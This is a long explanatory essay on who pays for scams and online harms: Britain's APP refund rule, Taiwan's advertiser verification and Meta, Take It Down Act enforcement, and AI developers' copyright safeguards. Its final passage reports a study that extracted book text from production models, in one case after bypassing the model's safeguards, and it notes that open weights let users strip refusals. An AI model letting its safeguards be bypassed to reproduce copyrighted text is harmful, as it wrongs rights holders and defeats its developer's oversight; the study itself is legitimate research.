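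Fraud varies more between firms than the difficulty of preventing it can explain. In 2023, the British firms with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the best, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Some of this gap must come from differences in customers, since fraudsters prefer firms where they can open an account quickly. But a firm can change how it opens accounts, so high fraud is partly a result of its own decisions.

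### Britain's refund rule

For years British victims of APP fraud got refunds only if their bank chose to give them. In 2016 the consumer group Which? filed a "super-complaint", a formal complaint that the regulator had to answer, and then campaigned for compulsory refunds. The banks first responded with a voluntary code, which took effect in 2019. By 2023 firms that had signed the code were refunding 68% of their customers' APP losses. The other firms were refunding 17%, or 48% if TSB, which ran its own refund guarantee, is included.

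Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and it recovers half the cost from the firm that received the money. The main limits are:

- The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100.
- A bank can refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, for example by ignoring its warnings, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.
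- The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but only for payments between UK accounts. It excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, in most cases, payments between a person's own accounts.
- Victims must report the scam within 13 months.

Suppose a victim sends £10,000 to a fraudster's account at another bank. If the victim's bank refunds the full amount, each bank now pays £5,000. Previously, the receiving bank usually paid nothing, even though it had opened the fraudster's account and could see money from strangers arriving in it. Sharing the cost has the same drawback as with cards, because a bank that prevents a scam saves only half the refund, but the receiving bank now has more at stake than before.

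### The first year of compulsory refunds

The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate it. Frontier collected monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments and interviewed many of them. It compared the rule's first 12 months with April to December 2023, leaving out the months in between because firms were already preparing for it. To treat both periods alike, it counted the value of only those scams that victims reported within six months.

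On this measure, monthly losses were about 21% below their 2023 average, equivalent to £73 million a year. The total value of payments grew over the same period, so losses fell further as a share of payments, from £181 to £116 per £1 million. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, and rose again in spring and summer 2025 as small purchase scams increased.

This comparison has no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Other measures also began at about the same time. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule, a new law allowed banks to hold suspicious payments for longer. The regulator also extended a service that checks whether the payee's name matches the account, as Frontier Economics notes in its technical report. The largest banks had offered this check since 2020, so extending it probably explains little of the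 fall. The power to delay payments is harder to rule out as a cause, because banks gained it just as liability gave them a reason to use it.

The differences between firms are better evidence than the total. Among the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, the rate fell by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by no more than 23%, and at some it didn't fall. Outgoing fraud followed a similar pattern, with falls of 43% to 88% at the five firms where it had been highest. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next by chance, so some of this would have happened anyway. But chance alone is unlikely to produce falls this large at all five of the worst firms.

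Firms also did more where the rule changed their costs more. Those that had signed the voluntary code were already refunding many victims, and they described the rule as speeding up work they had planned. For them the main change was the new liability for incoming fraud, and one said that without the rule it wouldn't have made major changes to catch accounts that fraudsters used to receive money. Firms outside the code more often reported new investment. A review led by one such firm's chief executive resulted in new machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" and said its losses were about half what it had forecast. Interviews are weaker evidence than payment data, since firms may tell a regulator's consultant what it wants to hear, but here they are consistent with the payment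 data.

The regulator tried publicity first, publishing tables from October 2023 that compared fraud and refunds at the 14 largest banking groups. Firms told Frontier Economics that they used the tables mainly to compare themselves with competitors, and few mentioned the tables without prompting. Banks that ranked badly did not clearly lose more customers afterwards. The regulator settled the final refund rule only two months after the first tables came out, so the tables had little time to have an effect on their own. Still, the result fits the view that customers put little pressure on companies to prevent fraud, even when they can compare companies' records.

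### Counting the gains

Frontier Economics also estimates that consumers gained £73 million a year, the same amount by which losses fell. Of this gain, £39 million came from refunds rising from 54% to 65% of losses. The other £34 million is money that fraudsters would have taken and banks would not have refunded under the old arrangements. The two totals match because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller amount, which left their overall refund bill unchanged. Customers therefore received the whole benefit of the fall in fraud, and adding the two figures together would count the same money twice.

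Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud. Subtracting that from the fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Most firms could absorb the cost, although one firm's refunds rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue. Banks argue that technology companies should also pay, since about two-thirds of APP cases start online.

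The net benefit depends heavily on frauds that the main estimate leaves out. Some fraudsters seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. After several stable years, losses on transfers to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the added losses would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and the main estimate already includes many of them.

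The figures also leave out scams that victims are slow to report. Frontier Economics calculates that losses would be down by another £18 million a year if these scams fell as much as the rest. If that amount is included and all the extra foreign losses are attributed to the rule, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule's benefits have probably exceeded its costs, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is reasonable, but nobody can measure how much fraud would have grown.

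The £18 million is also doubtful. Frontier Economics argues that banks have at least as much reason to stop scams that are reported slowly as those reported quickly, because the slowly reported ones tend to be larger. But investment scams take up to 18 months to report on average, according to a firm that represents victims. Banks don't have to refund claims made after 13 months, so they are less liable for the scams that take longest to discover.

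### Why reported losses are still rising

UK Finance's figures seem to contradict the evaluation, since they show APP losses rising in 2025 and early 2026. One reason is that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Many of the claims closed in 2025 therefore came from scams that began before the rule. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% that year to a record £221.5 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. That increase accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise in APP losses. UK Finance also includes foreign payments and business customers, which the rule mostly excludes.

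This explanation weakens over time. With an 18-month delay, an investment scam reported in the first half of 2026 would have taken place in the second half of 2024, around the time the rule took effect. If the rule has reduced these scams too, the losses UK Finance reports for them should start to fall in late 2026 or 2027. If those losses keep rising, the 21% fall will look more like a change in the kind of fraud than a lasting reduction.

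### Careless customers and false claims

Critics of compulsory refunds warned that customers would take more risks with their money or invent scams to claim it back. British bankers had made a similar objection to the American rule on cash machines, predicting an "avalanche" of false claims. But Anderson reported that customers' false claims cost the average US bank about $15,000 a year.

Frontier Economics found little sign of careless customers or false claims. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been careless and 0.5% because they judged that the customer was lying. The Payment Systems Regulator likewise says there is no evidence of "reckless consumer behaviour". But these figures include only the cases that banks could prove. Several banks said that the standard of care was hard to enforce even when they thought a customer had ignored obvious warnings,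 and a few suspected that false claims had increased. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for carelessness, while others rejected none.

The objection that refunds make consumers careless has not been properly tested yet. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the refund rule existed, and the rest could not have become careless because of it. The risk may increase as more people learn about the rule.

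## Laws that make platforms answer for scams and intimate images

Britain made banks pay for scams that often begin with an ad on another company's website. Other governments have imposed duties on the websites themselves. Taiwan is the most informative example because leaked documents show how Meta's staff calculated the cost of not complying.

### Taiwan's $180,000 fines

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered social media platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but months later it still hadn't satisfied the regulators, according to reporting republished by the Pulitzer Prizes.

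In July 2024, Taiwan passed a broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which put advertising platforms under the supervision of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains. Platforms had to verify every advertiser, and regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would cost less than breaking the law. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

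Meta estimated that ads breaking its rules against false advertising and banned products made up about 18% of its business in Taiwan, or $342 million a year. Meta would have had to pay 1,900 fines of $180,000 each to cancel out that income, and about 10,600 to cancel out all its advertising revenue there.

Taiwan's fine applied to each scam ad, so Meta saved money every time it stopped one, unlike with the fines of up to $1 billion that it expected to pay anyway.

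The ministry fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, far less than it had threatened. The *Taipei Times* (2025) reported the first penalty in May, NT$1 million (about $33,000) for twice failing to disclose who was behind an ad and who had paid for it. The largest was NT$15 million, also for missing information about advertisers, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*. A third fine followed notices from Taipei's city government, which reported 1,763 infractions to Meta in less than a month. The *Taipei Times* put that fine at NT$2.5 million, which is roughly $1,060 for each of the 77 infractions it said were failures to remove false ads.

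The ministry was also slow to start. In the spring of 2025, Taiwan News reported, the police criticised it for not having penalised Meta at all and complained that Meta took down scam posts only after being notified. But Meta was already measuring the effects of verification in Taiwan by March 2025, two months before the first fine, so it changed its behaviour because it expected to be fined.

### A fall of 96% or 29%

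The Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters at the end of 2025 that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%. By June 2026 the reductions had reached 99% and 98%, according to the ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026). But Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification reduced scam ads by 29% at most.

The figures differ mostly because Meta measured the immediate effect of verification alone, while the ministry measured the combined effect of everything Taiwan did over about two years. Besides requiring verification, the government scanned platforms with its own AI system, opened a website where people could report scams, and told platforms to remove the scams it confirmed. If verification stops 29 of every 100 scam ads, the other measures would have to stop 67 of the remaining 71 to produce a fall of 96%.

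Verification alone couldn't have achieved that. One Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those that had submitted their details. If that comparison is of totals, a third of the problematic advertising came from advertisers that had submitted their details.

The ministry's latest figures also measure the fall in high-risk financial and investment ads from the worst week of 2024, which exaggerates the fall, though probably not by much. Its software detected 77,484 of these ads that week and an average of about 388 a week in June 2026. If a typical week in 2024 had only a tenth as many ads as the peak, the fall would still be 95%.

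A bigger doubt is whether the ministry detects the scam ads that remain. Its figures cover two kinds of scam that its software can detect, so a fraudster who switched from fake investments to fake shops would no longer be counted. Meta has removed scam ads from the search results that regulators use in other countries, and similar targeted removal could account for part of the decline in Taiwan.

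Victims' losses would be a better measure. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology blog, losses fell 71% and reported cases fell 43% between August 2024 and July 2026. But those figures appear in an article about Meta's own anti-fraud work, and they compare only two months.

The reporting website may matter as much as the fines. From its launch in September 2024 to mid-July 2026, it received 1,105,170 reports. Officials confirmed 542,082 of them as fraud and now send platforms more than 20,000 removal notices a month. Eight volunteers filed more than 10,000 reports each. Olson's theory predicts that scattered victims will rarely organise for themselves. Here the state acts on behalf of users whose complaints Meta used to ignore, and it can check their evidence and fine the company.

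The check also prevents mistakes. Officials confirmed only about half of the reports, so a platform that removed every reported item might have removed nearly as many honest items as fraudulent ones.

Government notices account for only a small part of Meta's removals in Taiwan. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Meta says it took down 10.9 million scam ads there on its own initiative between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That is about 380,000 a month, which makes the police's complaint look exaggerated. It also means fraudsters kept trying in large numbers after verification became compulsory.

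### Ads that moved abroad

When Taiwan's law stopped an ad there, Meta's software showed it more often elsewhere. Many fraudsters target several countries with one campaign. If an advertiser splits $1,000 equally among five countries and loses access to one, the software can spend $250 in each of the other four instead of $200. Taiwan then has fewer scam ads, but the advertiser reaches about as many people as before and Meta keeps the money. A Meta document from March 2025 said the revenue had been "rerouted" and that the harm would move with it.

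Briefing notes for Zuckerberg included a warning that this could provoke the affected countries into passing their own laws. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw them.

Some of the scam ads that Taiwan's rules kept out moved to other countries. That is a fair objection to national rules, but the ads moved because Meta chose not to require the same verification elsewhere. If an advertiser wouldn't identify itself in Taiwan, Meta had reason to suspect it everywhere, and could have asked for the same documents before running its ads in Canada. Meta's staff recognised that only worldwide verification would reduce scams instead of moving them.

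Singapore also requires verification, but its government remains dissatisfied. In February 2024 the police reported that more than 90% of social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. In late 2025 the Ministry of Home Affairs said that Meta's products had "persistently been the most common platforms used by scammers". The ministry asked Meta for a formal explanation and planned to extend the verification rules, partly by requiring the use of facial recognition against the impersonation of public figures.

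Hong Kong's financial regulators accepted a voluntary charter that Meta's staff had helped draft. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording contained no new commitments and required no "additional product development". The regulators said they had no power of their own to require advertiser verification, so they may have accepted the charter because they could not get more. In Taiwan, Meta had to verify its advertisers by a deadline. Without comparable counts of scam ads in Hong Kong, we can compare only what Meta agreed to do, not how much fraud people there encountered.

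### Honest advertisers and their privacy

Verification imposes a cost on every advertiser, and the cost is highest for small ones relative to their budgets. If a platform passed on a $20 identity check, an agency with a budget of millions wouldn't notice, but a shop trying out a $50 campaign would pay 40% more, and some owners would give up on advertising. Meta doesn't appear to have published how many honest businesses stopped advertising in Taiwan, and this objection can't be judged without that figure.

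Platforms could limit the burden by checking new advertisers first. A 2022 analysis by Meta staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Low-quality products aren't necessarily fraudulent, but checking newcomers would still catch many more offenders per honest business than checking everyone.

Taiwan's disclosure rule also raises privacy problems. A sole trader may have to publish their own name to run an ad, and a platform that collects millions of identity documents becomes a target for thieves. But much of the protection against fraud doesn't depend on publication, because only the platform has to know who a banned advertiser is to stop them from returning under a new name. Publication mainly helps users, journalists and regulators, who can see, for example, that a supposedly local shop is advertising from abroad.

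### Who pays in Europe and Australia

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU member states agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that makes platforms reimburse banks for some fraud losses. A bank must refund a customer who is tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. If a platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, the bank can recover the refund from the platform. The largest platforms and search engines must also check that companies advertising financial services have permission to offer them. The deal allows a transition period of well over a year after formal adoption, so nobody can yet measure its effects.

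This arrangement would change who complains as well as who pays. Someone who loses €300 is unlikely to sue Meta, but a bank that has refunded 10,000 such customers has €3 million at stake, a legal department and records of every payment. The bank is what Galanter calls a repeat player. It would also have a reason to report scam ads promptly, because a platform owes nothing until it knows about the content.

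That condition also gives platforms more reason to respond quickly to complaints than to detect scam ads themselves. If a bank reports an ad on its third day, the platform bears none of the losses from the first two. The rule should cost Meta much less than the $9.3 billion its staff had estimated for broader liability in Europe and Britain.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Regulators can fine companies that don't, and victims can claim compensation through a complaints scheme that may divide the cost among several companies. Unlike a British victim of APP fraud, an Australian victim gets compensation only if a company failed in its duties.

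The Australian duties don't bind an industry until the government designates it, and in late 2025 the Treasury was still consulting on the designations and the detailed codes. Meta may have acted early, since a Reuters reporter's test ad faced a stricter check in Australia than in Britain.

### Suing Meta in America

American law has no equivalent, so people who sue over scam ads must first get past Section 230. Governments and consumer groups have also sued. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 for "knowingly and intentionally" exposing its users to fraud, citing Reuters' reporting, and Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations. The Consumer Federation of America, an alliance of consumer organisations, has sued too, and Rhode Island followed in October 2026. A government can seek penalties on behalf of thousands of people whose individual losses are too small to justify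 hiring a lawyer. Meta's internal documents also mention a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation into its ads for financial scams.

Meta usually wins when plaintiffs argue that it should have removed an ad, and it won such a case in Baltimore in June 2026. Plaintiffs have done better when they point to something Meta did or promised. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let victims of scam ads argue that the company had broken a promise in its terms of service to act against such ads. The court reasoned that a contractual duty doesn't depend on treating Meta as a publisher. Section 230 still barred the victims' other claims, including negligence. Contract claims are also an unreliable remedy, because a company can rewrite its terms to promise less.

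In June 2024, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose face had appeared in cryptocurrency scams. Forrest argued that Meta's advertising systems had helped shape the ads and had earned more from them because of his likeness. The judge ruled that Section 230 couldn't end the case at that early stage, but didn't decide whether Forrest's claims were true. The finding in *Bouck*, where Meta's AI tools had made the images and text, depends on a similar distinction between carrying an ad and helping to create it.

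The two Florida advisers' lawsuit shows how easily a case can fall outside these exceptions. After a judge dismissed their first complaint, they dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp group chats, which are end-to-end encrypted, so the company can't read them. Meta called the concession "fatal" when it moved to dismiss the amended complaint in May, Stanciuc reports. Whatever the court decides, the case illustrates a problem with many scams, which start in an ad that the platform can examine and continue in a private conversation that it can't.

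The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, may try a different approach. In September 2026 it asked for public comment on whether to extend its rule against impersonating businesses and government to "ad-optimization practices" that promote such scams, according to Newsroom America. Ad optimization is how a platform chooses who sees an ad. Meta acknowledges in its documents that people who click on one scam ad are likely to see more, because its software treats clicks as a sign of interest. A rule on ad optimization would address Meta's conduct rather than an advertiser's words. Meta could still invoke Section 230, since many courts have treated recommending other people's content as part of publishing it.

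### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

Since 19 May 2026, Congress has required platforms, through the Take It Down Act, to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The Act covers real and AI-generated images. The FTC can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026), and people who post the images can also face criminal charges (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

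A copyright owner can sue a platform, but the person in an intimate picture can't sue one under the Act and must rely on the FTC to take up the case. Every victim has the same right to removal, but how useful that right is depends on the FTC's priorities.

Platforms responded before the deadline. Between 12 and 19 May 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, searched 16 apps and platforms for a way to report sexual deepfakes. It found one on all except Apple's App Store, though some were hard to find and Bluesky's seemed to require an account. A Cornell student's review found that ads for paid removal services can push the platforms' free forms down the search results. Indicator didn't test whether the companies removed anything, so its check doesn't show whether X still ignores such reports, as it did in 2024.

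The FTC has so far enforced the removal duty through warnings, and it doesn't appear to have sued or fined a platform under it yet. Its chairman wrote to the heads of twelve large companies before the deadline. Afterwards the FTC warned another twelve that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image, that they seemed to have no removal process. In *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates told Axios that companies wouldn't comply properly until they were taken to court. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that missed the deadline.

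The best data on what happened to the images come from before the duty applied. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied two events. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. They counted weekly posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They then used the amount of other pornography on the same forums to estimate how much deepfake material would have been posted without these events, a technique called synthetic control.

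Deepfake posting stayed at or above the expected level on all three forums, and requests for new images increased. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved instead of stopping. Their conclusion is less certain because the increase on one forum began before either event, and because AI image generators were improving throughout the period, which would increase deepfakes but not the ordinary pornography used for comparison. The study is still good evidence that passing a law with no active enforcement didn't reduce the material on forums whose operators wanted to host it.

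Differences between national laws make deterrence harder. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, quotes a 4chan user who told British members in August 2025 that celebrity deepfakes were still legal in their country. Large platforms with American offices and advertisers have much more reason to obey the FTC than an anonymous forum does. The Act may therefore remove the images from the sites where most people would see them but leave them on the sites that specialise in them.

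### When removal costs nothing

The Act gives platforms little reason to check whether a request is honest. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that a valid request needs only a signature, the location of the image, contact details and a brief statement of good faith. The platform doesn't have to verify the claim or the claimant's identity. Unlike the DMCA, the Act has no counter-notice for the person whose post is removed and no penalty for a knowingly false request. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that these incentives produce a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries that people will use the Act against transgender people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech.

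Under the threshold formula, the danger seems to depend on how likely a fine is. Suppose a platform earns nothing from a picture and loses $50 in goodwill if it removes a lawful one. If it has a 1% chance of being fined $53,088 for leaving up an unlawful picture, it should remove any picture that is at least 9% likely to be unlawful. If the chance of a fine is only 0.01%, the threshold rises to about 90%, and the platform can ignore most disputed requests. Pfefferkorn expects enforcement to vary with politics, so that companies close to the administration, particularly X, have little to fear. The same law could then lead some platforms to remove too much and others too little.

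Nobody outside the companies can tell which is happening. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how often they comply, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them to add these numbers to their regular reports voluntarily. Copyright enforcement gives some reason for concern. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from the company that owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, describes continuing abuse of DMCA notices, increasingly with the help of AI, even though the DMCA, unlike the Act, threatens dishonest complainants with perjury.

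The EFF also warned that platforms might abandon encryption so that they can monitor private messages. Congress passed the Act without the safeguards the EFF had asked for.

An earlier exception to Section 230 shows how far companies may go to avoid liability. The Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018 exposed websites to more lawsuits over sex trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a site with intent to promote prostitution. Days after Congress passed it, and before the president signed it, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, which most users had visited to look for dates. Craigslist said it couldn't risk liability without endangering its other services.

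The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's main criminal provision in nearly three years. Prosecutors had closed Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, under older laws just before FOSTA took effect. The auditors also reported that many of the remaining sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for investigators to obtain evidence.

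Craigslist could afford to close its personals section because it charged nothing for the ads. Meta gets almost all its revenue from advertising, so it is much more likely to respond to liability by checking its advertisers than by closing its ad business. It may be more willing to leave a small market, and its staff did consider what it would cost to leave Taiwan. Platforms' responses also depend on how clearly the law defines their duty. FOSTA left websites to guess which ads might expose them to a lawsuit, whereas Taiwan told platforms what to check, so a company that had verified an advertiser knew it had met that part of the law.

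## What AI developers block in copyright, likeness and fraud

The laws on scams and intimate images mostly concern companies that carry other people's material. An AI developer's product writes the text or draws the picture itself, so the developer can block a request before any harmful content exists. If it fails to, it probably has less legal protection than those companies do. If immunity were the main reason enforcement against fraud and impersonation is weak, AI developers should be better than platforms at stopping them.

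### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can put safeguards in the training data, the model's behaviour, filters around the model, and checks on the user's account.

Leaving material out of the training data limits what a model can produce. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes DeepNude, a 2019 "undressing" app that couldn't generate images of men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. But the method is unreliable. Researchers have found that image models can generate child abuse images even after developers filter the training data.

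Developers also train models to refuse. People rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Filters are separate software that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. Some are classifiers, and others compare the answer with a reference file, such as a song's lyrics. Account checks include verifying a user's age or identity and closing the accounts of people who misuse the product.

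AI developers' filters, like those on platforms, can match a known song but not a new scam. Most safeguards disappear if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because users can then run the model without filters and train it not to refuse.

### Who makes the output

Section 230 may not protect chatbot developers, because it covers content that somebody else provides and a chatbot's answer is at least partly the developer's own. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, said in an article republished by the Pulitzer Prizes that producing troubling material is ethically and technically different from hosting it, but that the legal question is unresolved. The finding in *Bouck* that Meta's AI tools had helped to make the scam ads also suggests that AI output is partly the developer's own content. The DMCA's safe harbour for hosting companies is also a poor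 fit for chatbots, because it covers material that users store.

Even without immunity, a company is liable only if it did the copying or is responsible for a user who did. Music publishers suing Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, argue that Anthropic does the copying because it chose the training data and built the system that reproduces the lyrics (Concord Music Group, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic replies that the infringer is the person who types the request (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). A Munich court sided with rights holders on this question in November 2025, when it held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

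The question has mattered more in the United States since *Cox*, which limited companies' liability for what their customers do. Anthropic says that within weeks of the ruling, the publishers dropped their claims that it was responsible for its users' infringement. The image generator Midjourney has relied on *Cox* to try to narrow a suit by Hollywood studios. The studios answer that companies can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

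Copyright owners can also gather evidence more easily than scam victims. They can ask a chatbot for a song and save the answer, as the publishers' investigators did for 499 songs. Someone who loses money to a scam email can rarely tell whether AI wrote it, let alone which company's AI. The developer's H in the threshold formula is therefore close to zero for that email, even if no law protects the company.

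### A court-enforced safeguard for song lyrics

The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 and soon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. In January 2025 the two sides settled part of that request. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) commits Anthropic to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models and products. Anthropic can change the safeguards only if they remain about as effective. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate, then either explain in writing how and when it will respond or state that it won't. The publishers can also ask the judge to intervene quickly.

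Notice and takedown requires a company to deal with one copy at a time, while this agreement makes Anthropic accountable for how well its whole system works.

The lawsuit made Anthropic's safeguards enforceable and probably stronger, but it is less clear that it created them. The publishers now say that Anthropic added them only after the suit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Earlier they argued that Anthropic had safeguards before the suit and therefore must have known what its users were requesting. Judge Eumi Lee gave weight to that argument in October 2025 when she let their claims over users' infringement proceed, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*. Anthropic says it had long used safeguards and later strengthened them.

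The October ruling also shows that building a safeguard can be legally risky, because the safeguard may become evidence that the company knew about the harm. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge accepted at that stage that Anthropic could benefit from infringement, since the publishers alleged that the company earns money whenever users request lyrics. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway, so immediate revenue can't be the deciding factor in that choice.

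The potential damages are much larger than that revenue. Statutory damages for 499 songs could reach about $75 million if the infringement was wilful. The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs, seeking over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). The maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement of 20,000 songs are $3 billion.

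The safeguards seem to have improved. The publishers say that Claude once gave verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics for all 499 songs in the first suit when their investigators asked for them. They also found lyrics to songs including "White Christmas" in its answers after suing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026). But Anthropic said in August 2026 that the complaint in the second suit included no example of an infringing answer. It also noted that the publishers had acknowledged that it had "refined and expanded" its safeguards, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case* (2026). In November the judge dismissed claims in that suit but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The publishers had good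 reason to look for an example, but the lack of one doesn't prove that Claude no longer reproduces lyrics.

### Claims about training

The agreement to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics left open whether Anthropic could use them for training. In March 2025 the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on the songs while the case continued, because money could make up for any harm. The second suit is largely about how Anthropic obtained the songs, allegedly from pirate libraries. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in 2025 also concerned pirated copies.

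Copyright claims about training and outputs affect each other. In the authors' case, an earlier ruling had found that training on books could be fair use, and the authors hadn't shown that Claude gave users infringing copies. The music publishers argue that their case is different because they have examples of such copies. Filtering Claude's answers therefore helps Anthropic defend the training its business depends on, whereas blocking scam emails brings a developer no comparable benefit.

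It is harder to decide how to handle answers that borrow from songs without repeating them. At a hearing in October 2026, Judge Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Matching software can't determine whether such AI lyrics are fair use, just as it can't identify parody on YouTube.

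### Characters from film and television

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 because its models could generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. sued later that year. The studios pointed out in their complaint that Midjourney already had technology to block violence and nudity, and said it had ignored their requests to protect their characters. If so, Midjourney is a counterexample to the usual pattern, because even powerful complainants could not get it to act just by asking.

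Midjourney says training on the characters is fair use. The studios' lawyer has said the studios want Midjourney to stop copying their work, not to close (Sizov, *Midjourney*, 2026). In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). That will help the studios show what Midjourney copied, but it doesn't make Midjourney block any character.

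OpenAI gave way to copyright owners much faster. When it launched the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, owners had to ask OpenAI to exclude their characters. Users quickly filled the accompanying app with videos of SpongeBob and Pokémon. On 3 October, though no court had ordered a change, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control, closer to a system that requires their permission first.

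OpenAI also wanted to license the studios' characters. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed when OpenAI decided to close Sora in March 2026. Licensing has helped end music disputes too. Universal and Warner have settled with the song generator Udio and signed licensing deals with it, and Warner has settled with Udio's competitor Suno. YouTube had a similar reason to build Content ID, because it needed the record labels' catalogues.

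ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, faced the same complaints in February 2026 over its video generator Seedance 2.0. One widely shared clip showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Disney and Paramount sent legal demands, and within days ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against unauthorised use of copyrighted works and people's likenesses. The studios got this response from a company based outside the United States before any court had ruled, although the promise doesn't show that the safeguards work.

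### When copyright safeguards fail

AI developers' copyright safeguards can be weak. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four leading models the opening words of well-known books and repeatedly asked them to continue (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel and xAI's Grok 3 about 70%, even though the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% after they bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4% before refusing to continue.

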